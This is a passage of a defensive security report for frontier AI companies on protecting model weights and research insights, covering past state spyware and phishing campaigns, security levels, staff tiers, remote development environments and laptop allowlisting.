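| Poisoned Source, 2026 | Strong for the attacks, but no count of infected phones | Moderate to high, in Sekoia's own assessment | Low: any visitor with an old phone was exposed |
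| UNK_SweetSpecter, 2024 | Attempts only | Moderate: one company's assessment | Very high: targets included OpenAI employees |
| TA419, 2026 | Strong for the attempts, with no confirmed theft of an account | Moderate: one company's assessment | Moderate: AI policy experts outside the companies |
| Pegasus in Serbia, 2026 | Strong for the rector's phone | Spyware identified; Citizen Lab places the attacks within state repression | Low: political targets |

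None of these public cases shows anyone stealing model weights through an employee's device. The Safe intrusion shows that a state can get from a developer's laptop to a company's servers, and UNK_SweetSpecter showed interest in an AI company's staff, but none of the cases combines the two. A state may also have easier ways to benefit from a rival's model, such as distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

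### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

Kaspersky employs specialists in detecting intrusions and monitored its phones on a separate network, but the campaign against it still appears to have begun about four years before it was disclosed. An AI company that has never found spyware on an employee's phone may be unable to detect it.

Newer attacks may be harder to find afterwards. The Poisoned Source malware copied the targeted data and left nothing installed, so an examination a month later might find very little. A company that discovers an intrusion may keep it private to protect its reputation or because investigators ask it to.

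Public records can greatly undercount compromised devices. Suppose, for illustration, that companies discover one in five compromised devices and that one in five of those discoveries becomes public. Each compromise then has a 4 percent chance of becoming known. If foreign services had compromised 20 AI researchers' devices, there would still be a 44 percent chance that the public had heard of none of them.

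RAND puts a leading cyber power's capacity at more than 100 standard operations a year, while the table has seven cases covering about seven years. The comparison is rough, because RAND's figure is a capacity across all targets, but it suggests a similar gap, and the public probably learns of only a small part of the attacks.

### Why security companies' reports can exaggerate

Kaspersky, iVerify, Sekoia and Proofpoint all sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publish ambiguous findings that a company with nothing to sell might have set aside. Apple has the opposite interest, since it sells the iPhone partly on its security. The four companies' findings may still be true, and without them there would be hardly any public record of these attacks.

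Counting press articles can overstate the number of campaigns, because several articles may rely on the same investigation. At least four publications covered Poisoned Source within two days, and all of them relied on Sekoia's analysis for the attribution. The coverage of TA419 relied on Proofpoint in the same way.

Claims also tend to become more certain as others repeat them. iVerify wrote that there was no "smoking gun" proving exploitation and that the evidence on one phone might have an innocent explanation, but SecurityWeek reported that two phones showed clear signs of exploitation. A risk assessment should use the original investigators' wording, including their stated level of confidence.

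Security companies can report only the attacks they see, and what they see depends on where their customers are. Kaspersky noticed an attack on Russians because the attack hit Kaspersky itself, while American and European companies mostly publish on Russian and Chinese groups. The public record therefore probably understates operations by Western governments. This matters to AI developers outside the United States and to foreign researchers who work with them.

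### Planning without a reliable rate

A frontier AI company should expect foreign services to try to phish its staff, probably every year. China-linked groups have already targeted OpenAI employees and AI policy experts, and an attacker loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails.

The company should also assume that a campaign aimed at someone else can compromise any employee's out-of-date phone. It can measure this exposure by counting the phones that are missing security updates.

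Zero-click attacks that exploit unknown flaws are the hardest to plan for. In Operation Triangulation, someone used an expensive exploit chain on dozens of employees at one technology company, but we can't infer from this whether a particular AI researcher's chance of being attacked in a given year is 1 percent or 10 percent. For these attacks, a company learns more by asking what it would lose if one researcher's phone were compromised. A phone used only for travel bookings needs much less protection than one used to discuss unpublished training methods, even if both are equally likely targets.

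## Choosing how strict the rules should be, and for whom

Without a reliable estimate of how often attacks happen, a company has to base its rules on what each device could expose and which attackers it wants to stop. Strict rules also slow people down and make travel harder, which is a reason to apply the strictest ones to fewer people.

### Device and travel rules at each level

RAND's scale for protecting model weights and the scale for protecting insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues both list the measures a company would probably need at each level. The table gives the main ones for devices, remote work and travel. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the measures for insights add to those for weights.

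| Level | For weights, from RAND | For insights, from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updates within two weeks; a second login check for sensitive accounts; antivirus software; automatic screen locks | EDR on devices that store insights; macros (small programs inside documents) off by default |
| 2 | Updates within 7 days; physical security keys for sensitive actions; encrypted disks; no personal use of work devices; no work over unprotected Wi-Fi | MDM on phones and laptops; approved browser extensions only; no sensitive insights in texts, personal email or unmanaged messaging apps |
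| 3 | Critical updates within two days; no network access for devices that break the rules; USB ports closed to unapproved devices | No personal devices for research; locked-down email on phones; unneeded ports disabled; no USB drives; periodic deep inspection of the most sensitive devices |
| 4 | Devices that offer attackers far fewer openings, such as Chromebooks; only approved programs; constant checks for signs of compromise; limits on phones near the network | Phones in Lockdown Mode, which restricts features to make attacks harder; remote work only from approved fixed locations; approval before international travel; frequent hardware replacement |
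| 5 | Hardware and software only from the company itself or extremely reliable sources; nearly all work with the weights done in person | No remote work on insights; travel limits that can amount to a ban; possibly living quarters on site |

The first two levels cost little, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers already meet them. These levels also stop some state attacks. Sekoia reports that up-to-date phones were safe from the Poisoned Source campaign, so a rule requiring updates within a week would have protected most of the phones the campaign targeted.

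Staff start to notice the rules at level 3. The ban on personal devices covers even VPN connections and remote control of a work computer, so a researcher could not check an experiment from her own phone at the weekend. Inspectors may also take a sensitive laptop apart to look for hidden radios or devices that record typing.

Level 4 restricts work to offices that meet set physical and monitoring requirements, which rules out most homes as well as hotels and conferences. Strict application allowlisting also begins at this level. RAND expects popular machine-learning software to fail the security review because it depends on so many other programs. Securing that software or building a replacement would take a company a great deal of work.

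RAND's security scale for model weights has no travel rules, probably because the weights stay on servers when a researcher leaves the country. Her knowledge and the files on her laptop go with her, so a company that followed only that scale would have no rules to protect them on trips.

Level 4 is the first level meant to stop the routine operations of leading intelligence services. Level 3 rules may still defeat many state attacks, but a company at that level can't use these scales to claim it is secure against states.

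### How much weight the levels can bear

The 2026 scale describes what a company would probably need to do to protect a certain insight against a certain class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of insight and attacker to the company, and they do not rank the measures within a level. A company at ISL2 that can afford only half of the ISL3 measures this year therefore has to decide for itself which half to start with.

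The levels come from expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part in the 2026 study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which of those a company could prevent. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and collected comments on a draft.

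Only one participant listed AI research as a field of expertise, while three listed human intelligence attacks. The group was therefore better placed to judge how a spy would approach a researcher than how much a travel ban would slow down a research team. RAND's earlier study drew on 32 interviewees, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, so it probably better reflects the burden on those companies. Both studies used past attacks as evidence, but neither tested whether a company at a given security level stops the attackers that level is meant to stop.

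### Different levels for weights and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that might aim for level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Engineers who work with the weights would then use stripped-down laptops that run only approved programs. A researcher who never touches the weights would have an ordinary managed laptop that she could use at home and take to conferences.

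Training code complicates this division because an attacker who compromises an ordinary laptop may be able to use the code to reach the weights. If the researcher can change that code without a second person's approval, the company would have to give her a level 4 laptop or take away her ability to change it. The company can identify such cases from the diagram of each person's access, but not from job titles.

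The choice also depends on what gives the company its lead. Combining Level 4 for weights with ISL2 for insights makes sense if the company's methods are mostly public and its advantage comes from computing power. It makes much less sense if rivals have plenty of chips and lack only the company's unpublished training method.

### Sorting staff into tiers

Suppose 500 employees can open a company's most sensitive code, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of having a device compromised. The chance that no device is compromised in a year is 0.995^500, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 92 percent. If only 50 people have access, that chance falls to about 22 percent.

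If all 500 people kept their access, the company would have to cut each person's chance of compromise to a tenth of its current level to get the same improvement from device security alone. Removing access that people rarely use is probably easier. But it doesn't solve the problem, because even the group of 50 would have a 71 percent chance of at least one compromise over five years.

The calculation assumes that compromises are independent, but they often aren't. One flaw can affect hundreds of identical laptops, and the attackers in Operation Triangulation got into dozens of phones at a single company. When compromises cluster like this, a company has more years with none and an occasional year with many.

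The calculation also assumes that attackers put the same effort into each person regardless of how many people have access. If they focused all the effort they would have spread over 500 people on the 50, each person's chance of being compromised might rise to 5 percent, and the chance of at least one compromise would return to 92 percent. A company therefore needs stricter rules as well as a smaller group, and it can support those rules more easily for 50 people than for 500.

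An invented company with 1,500 employees might use three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs in it | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| High: 50 people | Anyone who can change code that runs near the weights, grant access rights, install software on other people's laptops, or see all of a sensitive project | Level 4: stripped-down laptop, phone in Lockdown Mode, no sensitive work outside approved offices, approval before international travel |
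| Middle: 450 people | Researchers and engineers who work on one part of a sensitive project | Level 3: company devices only, critical updates within two days, no USB drives, restricted email on phones |
| Basic: 1,000 people | Everyone else | Level 2: managed and encrypted devices, updates within a week, approved browser extensions |

Under RAND's level 3, at most 50 people may directly access the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

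Seniority is a poor guide to someone's tier. A junior IT administrator who can install programs on every laptop belongs in the high tier, because an attacker with that account could reach everyone else. An assistant who reads the chief scientist's email belongs there too. A vice-president of sales may need only the basic rules at home but stricter ones for a trip to a country whose government wants the company's technology. Travel rules should therefore depend on the destination as well as the tier.

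Device tiers fail if information moves freely between them. When someone in the high tier pastes a training method into a company-wide chat channel, the method can end up on 1,500 devices, most of which have only basic protection. The company has to restrict access to documents and chat channels using the same tiers it uses for devices.

When a job change within the company moves an employee up a tier, they should get a new laptop, because the old one may already be compromised. If the change moves them down, they should lose the old access the same day. The list of high-tier employees also needs protection, since a foreign service could use it to choose targets.

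### Whether the strictest rules are worth their cost

The experts in both studies argued most about measures at levels 4 and 5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND's interviewees also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

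In the 2026 study, some specialists in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it had seen.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, people who wanted strict security and people who stressed its effect on productivity generally agreed that the threat called for it and that it would hurt productivity. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity in a particular company. That depends on the value of the company's insights, which the study did not try to estimate.

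Strict rules make researchers less productive. A researcher at ISL4 cannot open sensitive code on the road or use an AI coding assistant that sends it to an outside vendor. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, though researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. If strict rules took up a tenth of each person's working time, the company would lose the equivalent of five full-time employees by applying them to 50 people, and 50 by applying them to 500.

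Supporters of strict rules can reply that a theft may wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. Some of the drawbacks of these rules are also avoidable. A frontier AI company can run its own coding assistant internally, and copy-resistant interfaces reduce the need to take access away from researchers.

The effect on recruitment is harder to quantify, because neither study measured how many researchers would refuse a job over such rules. ISL4 requires some staff to report relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion, and it includes company review of their papers and social media. A researcher with several job offers may choose an employer that asks for less. If strict rules drive away a current employee, she leaves with knowledge of the company's insights, and former employees are one way such insights leak.

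Tiers limit this problem to a small group, whom the company can pay more. Common rules across the industry would limit it further, because researchers could not avoid them by moving to a competitor. Work on such rules has begun for level 5. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, to produce a technical standard. The project's roughly 50 participants include decision-makers from AI companies.

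The SL5 Task Force wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A company could then put off the daily burdens until it thought the danger justified them. This works only if the slow preparations are complete, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings and staff vetting can take years. Device and travel rules are easier to keep in reserve, because a company can set up the laptops and approve the programs in advance. But tightening the rules later can't recover anything attackers have already copied.

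Unequal treatment by nationality is the most sensitive issue. The 2026 scale first introduces such a limit at ISL5, which restricts access to certain insights to people within one country's security clearance system, such as cleared US persons. Supporters can point out that a government can investigate such people more thoroughly. Foreign services can also pressure people whose relatives live within their reach. RAND cites a news report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families.

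That example also shows that nationality is a poor measure of the danger, because the people under pressure were not Russian citizens. They were probably vulnerable because Russia could reach their families. A security clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either. RAND's examples of insiders include two American officials, Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba. A foreign researcher's phone is also no easier to hack than an American colleague's if both researchers follow the same rules.

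Even a travel rule that never mentions nationality can affect people very unequally. If a company bans trips to China for everyone in its high tier, one researcher may miss a conference while another can't visit her parents. The ban may still be justified for someone who knows how the company trains its newest model. A company could let most other employees visit family there if they leave their work devices at home, which protects the data on those devices.

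## Keeping code and weights off laptops

Strict laptop rules are easier to tolerate when the laptops hold very little. If a researcher's code stays on company servers and her laptop only gives access to it, a thief who takes the laptop gets little more than hardware. An attacker who controls the laptop while she works is harder to defend against.

Local copies often appear without anyone deciding to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who asks a colleague about a training recipe that saves her company a great deal of computing power. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel, and she downloads it to her laptop. The recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody records the copy, so the company can't later find out how many copies exist.

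### Four ways to work on the same code

Many engineers copy the code repository to their laptop and edit it there. This copy, called a clone, usually includes the project's history, so it may contain passwords that someone deleted years ago.

A remote development environment keeps the code on a company server. The editor still runs on the laptop, but it opens and saves files over the network. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), can do this through an extension called Remote-SSH. SSH is a standard encrypted way to control another computer.

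With a remote desktop, the editor runs on the server too. The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives images of the screen.

A thin client is a device that only displays and controls a remote computer. It has no email program and its user can't install software, so an attacker has far fewer ways to break into it.

| Arrangement | What stays on the disk | What a thief of the switched-off device can read if its encryption fails | What an attacker in live control can do |
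|---|---|---|---|
| Code copied to the laptop | Repositories, notebooks, keys, old versions | All of it | Copy everything in seconds and use the keys to reach more |
| Editor connected to a remote machine | Settings, server addresses, keys, sometimes unsaved changes | Fragments of code, and keys that may still work | Copy any file the engineer can open and run commands on the remote machine |
| Remote desktop on an ordinary laptop | The remote-desktop program, saved logins, sometimes pieces of screen images | Very little code, possibly a login | Read the screen, type commands and use the open session |
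| Thin client | The operating system and a key that identifies the device | Almost nothing | The same as with a remote desktop, but getting control is harder |

If the disk encryption works and the thief doesn't have the password, the thief can learn almost nothing from a switched-off device in any of the four arrangements. A company that worried only about ordinary theft could therefore leave code on encrypted laptops.

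Encryption protects a sleeping laptop less well than one that is switched off, because the key is still in its memory. Hibernation saves the contents of memory to the disk, including any code that a program had open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to disable hibernation at ISL3. They also want companies to manage encryption keys centrally, so that they can destroy the key to a missing laptop.

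The arrangements differ most when an attacker controls a running laptop. An editor has to fetch a file to display it, and the same connection can fetch every other file the engineer has permission to read. *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas* describes the helper program that VS Code runs on the remote machine. The helper can browse the file system, edit any file, open command lines and keep itself running. An attacker who takes over the editor can do all of this too.

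A remote desktop makes bulk copying much slower. Suppose an attacker wants a 50-megabyte repository with 40 characters to a line, and the screen shows 60 lines at a time. The attacker would need to record about 21,000 screens, which would take almost six hours at one screen per second, compared with four seconds to upload the files. An attacker who can run programs on the remote machine could speed this up by displaying the data in a denser form than text. A remote desktop also doesn't protect a one-page training recipe, which the attacker can read as soon as the researcher opens it.

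An editor connected to a remote machine is probably enough for most researchers who work on one part of a sensitive project. The few dozen people who can change code near the weights should have thin clients. They will still need email and the web, which the company could provide on a second device or a separate remote machine so that a malicious attachment doesn't open on the machine that holds the code.

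### Closing the remaining gaps

Many remote desktops share a clipboard with the laptop and let users drag files across. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies at ISL3 to limit or block screen capture, printing and copying into unmanaged programs, and to monitor any exceptions. A company can block copying in one direction only, so that an engineer can paste a web address into the remote machine but can't paste code out of it. It also has to turn off file transfer, or users can move the code out as a file.

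To block screen capture, the remote-desktop program relies on the laptop's operating system to leave the program's window out of screenshots. An attacker who controls the operating system can capture the window anyway, and a phone camera can still photograph the screen. These settings mainly prevent careless copying by staff. They help even less with an editor connection, because the editor has to read the files to work.

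Short sessions limit the value of a stolen session token. If the 12-hour tokens in the Safe{Wallet} attack had lasted only one hour, the attackers would have had to steal a new one every hour, which they could do only while they still controlled the laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same idea to administrators at ISL3, who receive extra rights for a specific task and lose them after a set time.

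A key can stay valid for years, so companies need to stop attackers from copying it. An SSH key is often a small file that any program able to read it can steal. A security chip can instead create the key internally and never release it. To check the engineer's identity, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and only the signature leaves the chip. An attacker on the laptop can ask the chip for signatures, but they can't copy the key and keep using it after the company disconnects the laptop.

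The server can also check the laptop's condition at login, including whether the company manages it, whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest updates. At ISL3, access decisions consider the laptop's condition along with the user's role, project and location. Software on the laptop reports these details about its condition, and an attacker may be able to falsify them. A signed report from the security chip about how the laptop started up makes falsifying them harder. The server should repeat the check during the session, since an attacker may compromise the laptop after login.

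### Speed and cost

Uber's *Devpod* (2022) describes a large deployment of remote development environments, called Devpods. Its developer platform served 5,000 core engineers, and more than 60 percent of the company's software engineers had adopted Devpods by November 2022. Each Devpod offered up to 48 processor cores and 96 gigabytes of memory. Long, complex builds (turning source code into a working program) ran 2.5 times faster than on laptops, and typical builds ran 1.8 times faster. Although Uber's largest repository had more than 70 million lines of code, 95 percent of checks for changed files finished in under four seconds.

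Uber's engineers liked Devpods mostly for their speed, though the company also wanted better security. Large repositories are slow to copy to any machine. According to InfoQ (2026), cloning Uber's repository of Go code takes about 15 minutes and more than 40 gigabytes of disk space. Slack wanted its engineers to stop maintaining code on their laptops because doing so was so much trouble, and it aimed to give them a fresh remote environment within a couple of minutes.

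These figures show that thousands of engineers can work this way, but not that Uber's code stayed off their laptops. Using Devpods was voluntary, and up to 40 percent of engineers had not adopted them. A company that makes this change for security has to move everyone, including people who like their current setup. The change may be smaller for AI researchers than it was for Uber's engineers, because the researchers' large experiments already run on remote servers.

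The main drawback is delay. With a remote desktop, each keystroke must travel to the server and back before the letter appears. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a researcher 10,000 kilometres from the server would wait at least a tenth of a second for every letter. An editor running on the laptop avoids most of this delay by showing the letter immediately and sending the change afterwards. Uber placed its Devpods in five regions across the United States, the Netherlands, India and Brazil to keep delays short. Red Hat (2021), a software company, also names network delay as the problem with using laptops only to access virtual machines.

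The chat service Discord reports that its engineers had delays and dropped connections on unstable networks, and says no remote setup can match the performance of working on the local machine. Its account may still be consistent with Uber's, because a powerful server helps most with long builds, while a poor connection is most disruptive when someone is making small changes and wants to see the result at once.

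Outages also affect everyone at the same time. Uber's cloud provider limited the availability of Devpods to 99.5 percent, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. If those hours were spread evenly over the day and nobody could work during them, 5,000 engineers would together lose the equivalent of 25 engineers' full-time work.

Uber does not say what a Devpod costs, but says it kept the cost well below that of commercial products. It shuts down idle environments, moves their disks to cheaper storage and packs the active ones onto fewer machines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why are Cloud Development Environments Spiking in Popularity, Now?* points out that a software engineer at a large American technology company earns more than 100 times the price of a high-end laptop each year. A remote environment that cost as much as three such laptops a year would add less than 3 percent to the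 cost of employing the engineer. A setup that made the engineer 5 percent slower would cost more than that in lost work, so a company should not save money by giving researchers slow machines.

JetBrains' *Should Your Company Adopt Remote Development* (2024) suggests that local development may still be cost-effective for teams of up to 30 developers. JetBrains sells a remote development product, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the case for local development. Its advice concerns cost, though, and a team of 20 with a valuable training method may still need the protection that remote development offers.

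### Moving a research team

The company should get the remote environment working before it removes code and weights from researchers' laptops. It can try the setup for a few weeks with one team that includes someone who works far from the servers. If the new environment is slower than a laptop, researchers will look for ways to keep their local copies.

The next step is an inventory of what the laptops hold.

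| What to look for | Where it may be | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Clones, compressed archives, backups | Save unfinished work to the server, then erase the copies |
| Notebooks, which mix code, notes and results | Desktop and download folders | Move them to a notebook service on the servers |
| Checkpoints, the copies of weights saved during training | Experiment folders, external drives | Move them to the guarded storage for weights |
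| Caches | Editors, browsers, chat programs, folders that sync to the cloud | Clear them and turn off local storage where possible |
| Keys and passwords | Settings files, command histories, notebooks | Cancel them and issue new ones |

Coding notebooks save their output with the code, so one file may contain a training method, a chart showing that it works and a sample of the training data. Checkpoints of small test models also fit on a laptop. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, and its structure may reveal the design of a much larger one. RAND warns that less secure copies leave weights open to theft even when security is otherwise comprehensive.

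The company can find many of these items by searching laptops with its management software. Server logs also help, because they show who cloned a repository or downloaded a checkpoint, including onto devices the company doesn't manage. The company should also ask researchers, who may remember a backup drive at home that no scan can reach, and promise not to punish anyone for copies they report.

Keys need different treatment from files. Someone may already have copied a key from the laptop, and moving the key to a server would leave any stolen copy valid. The company should cancel every key it finds on a laptop and create the replacements in security chips.

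Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk for some time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept overwriting the data, destroying the disk, or cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key so that the data can't be read. The simplest approach is probably to give each researcher a freshly installed laptop and erase the old one completely.

The company then has to prevent new copies, most reliably by blocking them on the server. If the code repository accepts clone requests only from the remote development machines, a researcher can't clone it to her laptop by accident, and neither can an attacker who controls the laptop. The company should restrict checkpoint storage in the same way.

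Controls on the device can block transfers that the server allows. For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose labeling sensitive files so that the operating system can prevent someone from saving them to an unapproved folder or syncing them to a private cloud account. At ISL4, the label also stays with the contents when they are copied or exported. Any temporary copy outside the designated storage must expire, for example when the project ends.

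Finally, the company has to check that the move worked. It should scan the laptops again and confirm that the server blocks an attempt to clone a repository onto one of them. If, for example, 400 laptops held three copies each and the search found 95 percent of the copies, 60 would remain. The same search would probably miss those 60 again, so the company should compare the results with the server's download logs.

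OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) shows the risk of leaving even a few devices without new security controls. Attackers put malware into a widely used open-source package, and the malware infected two employees' devices. OpenAI was already introducing controls that would have prevented the download, including a rule against installing newly published packages, but those two devices did not have them yet. The attackers stole credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access, and OpenAI had to replace the certificates that identify its apps as genuine. The company says it found no evidence that its intellectual property was compromised.

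Moving the code to servers would not by itself have prevented an attack like this. A developer who installs a malicious package in a remote environment runs the malware there, next to the code. But the company can control a server more tightly than a laptop, for example by limiting where it can send data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want developers to open unknown outside code in a separate environment that contains no sensitive files. Passwords and certificates should not be in the repositories.

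### How code returns to laptops

Offline work is the most understandable reason for an exception. A researcher may have a long flight or a deadline during an outage, but a manager who approves one local copy will find it hard to refuse the next. Uber planned to let engineers keep working on their laptops when the remote environment failed, which requires keeping a copy of the code on the laptop. It also wanted to connect the Devpod's drive to the laptop so that users could move files easily. Both plans make sense for productivity but would weaken a security boundary. A stricter company could allow an expiring copy of one project and forbid offline work on anything more sensitive.

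Poor performance on remote machines encourages shadow copies, which are local copies that the company doesn't know about or has stopped tracking. At Discord, many engineers preferred to keep user interface code on their laptops and the rest on remote machines, because sending large files over the network slowed them down. When a change affected both parts, they had to keep two copies of the repository in sync. AI researchers might likewise keep notebooks and charts on their laptops if the remote versions respond slowly.

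Some companies deliberately keep local copies of their code. The payments company Stripe ran its code in the cloud but left the repositories and editors on developers' laptops, according to the programming blogger nelhage. One reason was that many editors did not work well with remote files. Such a company can truthfully say that it develops in the cloud, but an attacker who breaks into a laptop still gets the code. An assessor should therefore ask where the files are stored.

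### Attacks through the connection

Remote-access software can have flaws of its own. Shielder's *Remote Command Execution in Visual Studio Code Remote Development Extension* describes an old version that passed the remote machine's name to the connection program without checking it, so a specially written name could run commands on the laptop. STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code* (2024) lists a flaw in Remote-SSH that could give someone with limited access to a machine extra rights. Microsoft has fixed it, and in August 2026 its listed chance of being exploited within 30 days was less than 0.5%.

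A remote connection can endanger a laptop even when the software works as designed. Microsoft warns users of VS Code's Remote-SSH extension that a compromised remote machine could run code on their own computer. In *Vibe Hacking*, the security firm Calif describes finding such a route into an internal network, because a developer was using a compromised server for remote work in Cursor, an editor based on VS Code. An attacker who gets a malicious package onto a researcher's server could therefore reach the laptop, and from there the researcher's email and other servers. A remote desktop leaves fewer openings because only images and input need to cross the connection.

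An attacker can also use a compromised laptop to reach a server. VPN Central's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* describes a demonstration in which an attacker who controlled the laptop waited for the developer to connect, then used the editor's trusted connection without stealing separate credentials for the server. Storing the keys in a security chip would not have prevented this, because the developer logs in herself.

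Extensions give attackers another way in. On 18 May 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, was on Microsoft's marketplace for 18 minutes. Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) says the malicious version looked and behaved like the real one but installed a program that stole credentials. Some machines received it through an automatic update, so their users didn't have to do anything. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) confirms that one infected device belonged to an employee of GitHub, the code-hosting company.

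The attackers then cloned GitHub's internal repositories. They claimed to have taken about 3,800, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls the figure broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub detected the compromise the same day, isolated the device and began replacing its most important secrets. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* attributes the attack to a group that calls itself TeamPCP. GitHub does not suggest that a government was involved, but an intelligence service could use the same method.

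A remote environment might not have protected GitHub's code. VS Code's *Remote Development using SSH* explains that most extensions are on the remote machine, and only those that change the editor's appearance stay on the laptop. A malicious extension would then run beside the code with the developer's access. Approving extensions in advance helps only if the company also holds back automatic updates, because the attackers used a new version of a legitimate extension.

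Compartmentalisation would still limit the loss. The code server could also pause unusually large downloads until someone approves them, since hardly any engineer needs thousands of repositories in one day.

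## Hardening and monitoring research laptops

Even if a laptop stores no code, an attacker who compromises it can still use the researcher's open session. The company therefore has to stop malicious programs from running on the laptop and detect the ones that run anyway. The order of the controls matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, an attacker with administrator rights may be able to switch off the monitoring software.

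### The basic configuration

The company starts with verified boot, in which each part of the startup software checks the signature of the next part before running it. If malware has altered the core of the operating system, the check fails at the next restart. Verified boot does not stop malware that starts after the researcher logs in. The company also encrypts the disk at this step, because the security chip can withhold the disk's key if the startup software has changed.

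The next step is to remove administrator rights from the accounts researchers use every day. Malware then can't easily install a driver or disable other protections, though it can still read the researcher's files and session tokens. Researchers sometimes need these rights, for instance to install a graphics driver. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose temporary rights for administrators at ISL3, and the same approach would work here. Each use leaves a record that the security team can review.

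Mobile device management (MDM) can install operating system and browser updates by the company's deadline, but it often misses programs that researchers installed themselves. Some updates also have no effect until the laptop restarts, so the company should check which versions are running rather than which updates it has sent.

Closing ports covers both physical sockets and network connections. Blocking USB drives is not enough, because a malicious USB device can pose as a keyboard and type commands. A firewall should refuse incoming network connections. Coding notebooks need a separate check, since a badly configured notebook program may let anyone on the same Wi-Fi run code on the laptop. The software company GitLab's public *Laptop Security Configuration Standards* require the firewall on every laptop. GitLab also allows limited personal use, which RAND rules out at level 2.

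A browser extension with permission to read every page can read the code, chat and documents a researcher opens. The company has to approve each version of an extension, not just its name, as the Nx Console attack showed. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want staff to handle insights in a separate browser profile, virtual environment or device that can reach only approved sites.

### How allowlisting identifies a program

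Application allowlisting blocks every program the company hasn't approved, so it can stop malware that nobody has seen before. Antivirus software, by contrast, looks for programs that seem malicious. On macOS, a company can use Santa, an open-source tool developed at Google. Windows includes App Control for Business (formerly Windows Defender Application Control). Both check a program against a list of rules when it starts.

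| Rule | What it matches | Upkeep | How an attacker could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact version of a program | A new rule after every update | Persuade someone to approve the malicious file |
| Signer and program name | Every version of one product | Little | Compromise that product's releases |
| Signer | Everything a publisher signs | Very little | Compromise any of the publisher's products or steal its signing key |
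| Path | Any program in a certain folder | Almost none | Put a malicious program in the folder |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so almost any change to the file produces a different hash. Signer rules need less updating because developers usually sign each new version with the same identity. However, Santa does not check whether a signing certificate has expired or been revoked, according to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*. A company that learns of a stolen certificate therefore has to change its own rules. App Control has an optional setting that treats programs with revoked certificates as unsigned.

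Path rules are the weakest type of rule. The University of Utah (2019) advised using them in Santa only if no other option was available. By default, App Control accepts a path rule only if administrators alone can write to the folder, according to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*. That protection fails if researchers work from administrator accounts, because malware running under those accounts can also write to the folder.

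The two tools also resolve conflicts between rules differently. Santa applies the most specific rule that matches, so a company can block a publisher but allow one of its programs. According to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*, block rules in App Control always override allow rules, so the same two rules would block that program too. A company that uses both tools can't copy its rules from one to the other unchanged.

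By default, an App Control policy restricts only code that runs in the kernel. An administrator has to turn on another option before it restricts ordinary programs, so an active policy can protect much less than an assessor might assume.

### From observation to enforcement

Both tools can record what they would have blocked without blocking it. This is called monitor mode in Santa, where the enforcing mode is lockdown, and audit mode in App Control. HCL Software's *BigFix Application Control v2.x* identifies event 3076 in the Windows log as the main sign that enforcement would have blocked a file. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, adding the legitimate programs from the log to the policy, and then enforcing it.

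If malware is already on a laptop, it will appear in the same log, and an administrator who approves everything in the log will approve the malware too. It is safer to build the first list from a freshly installed laptop and review everything else separately. In Microsoft's example, an administrator scans a reference server, approves commercial software by publisher, and approves one unsigned internal program by hash. Approval by hash works for that program because it rarely changes, but most research code changes often.

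Observation doesn't reveal every problem. Microsoft describes a check on certain software components that applies only under enforcement and leaves no record when it fails, so a program can break without warning. A policy may also block the company's own management software, and then someone may have to repair the laptop by hand.

To limit such damage, the company can switch one department at a time, as North Pole Security suggests. Researchers' laptops are probably the ones a foreign intelligence service most wants, which is a reason not to leave them until last, even though researchers use the most unusual software.

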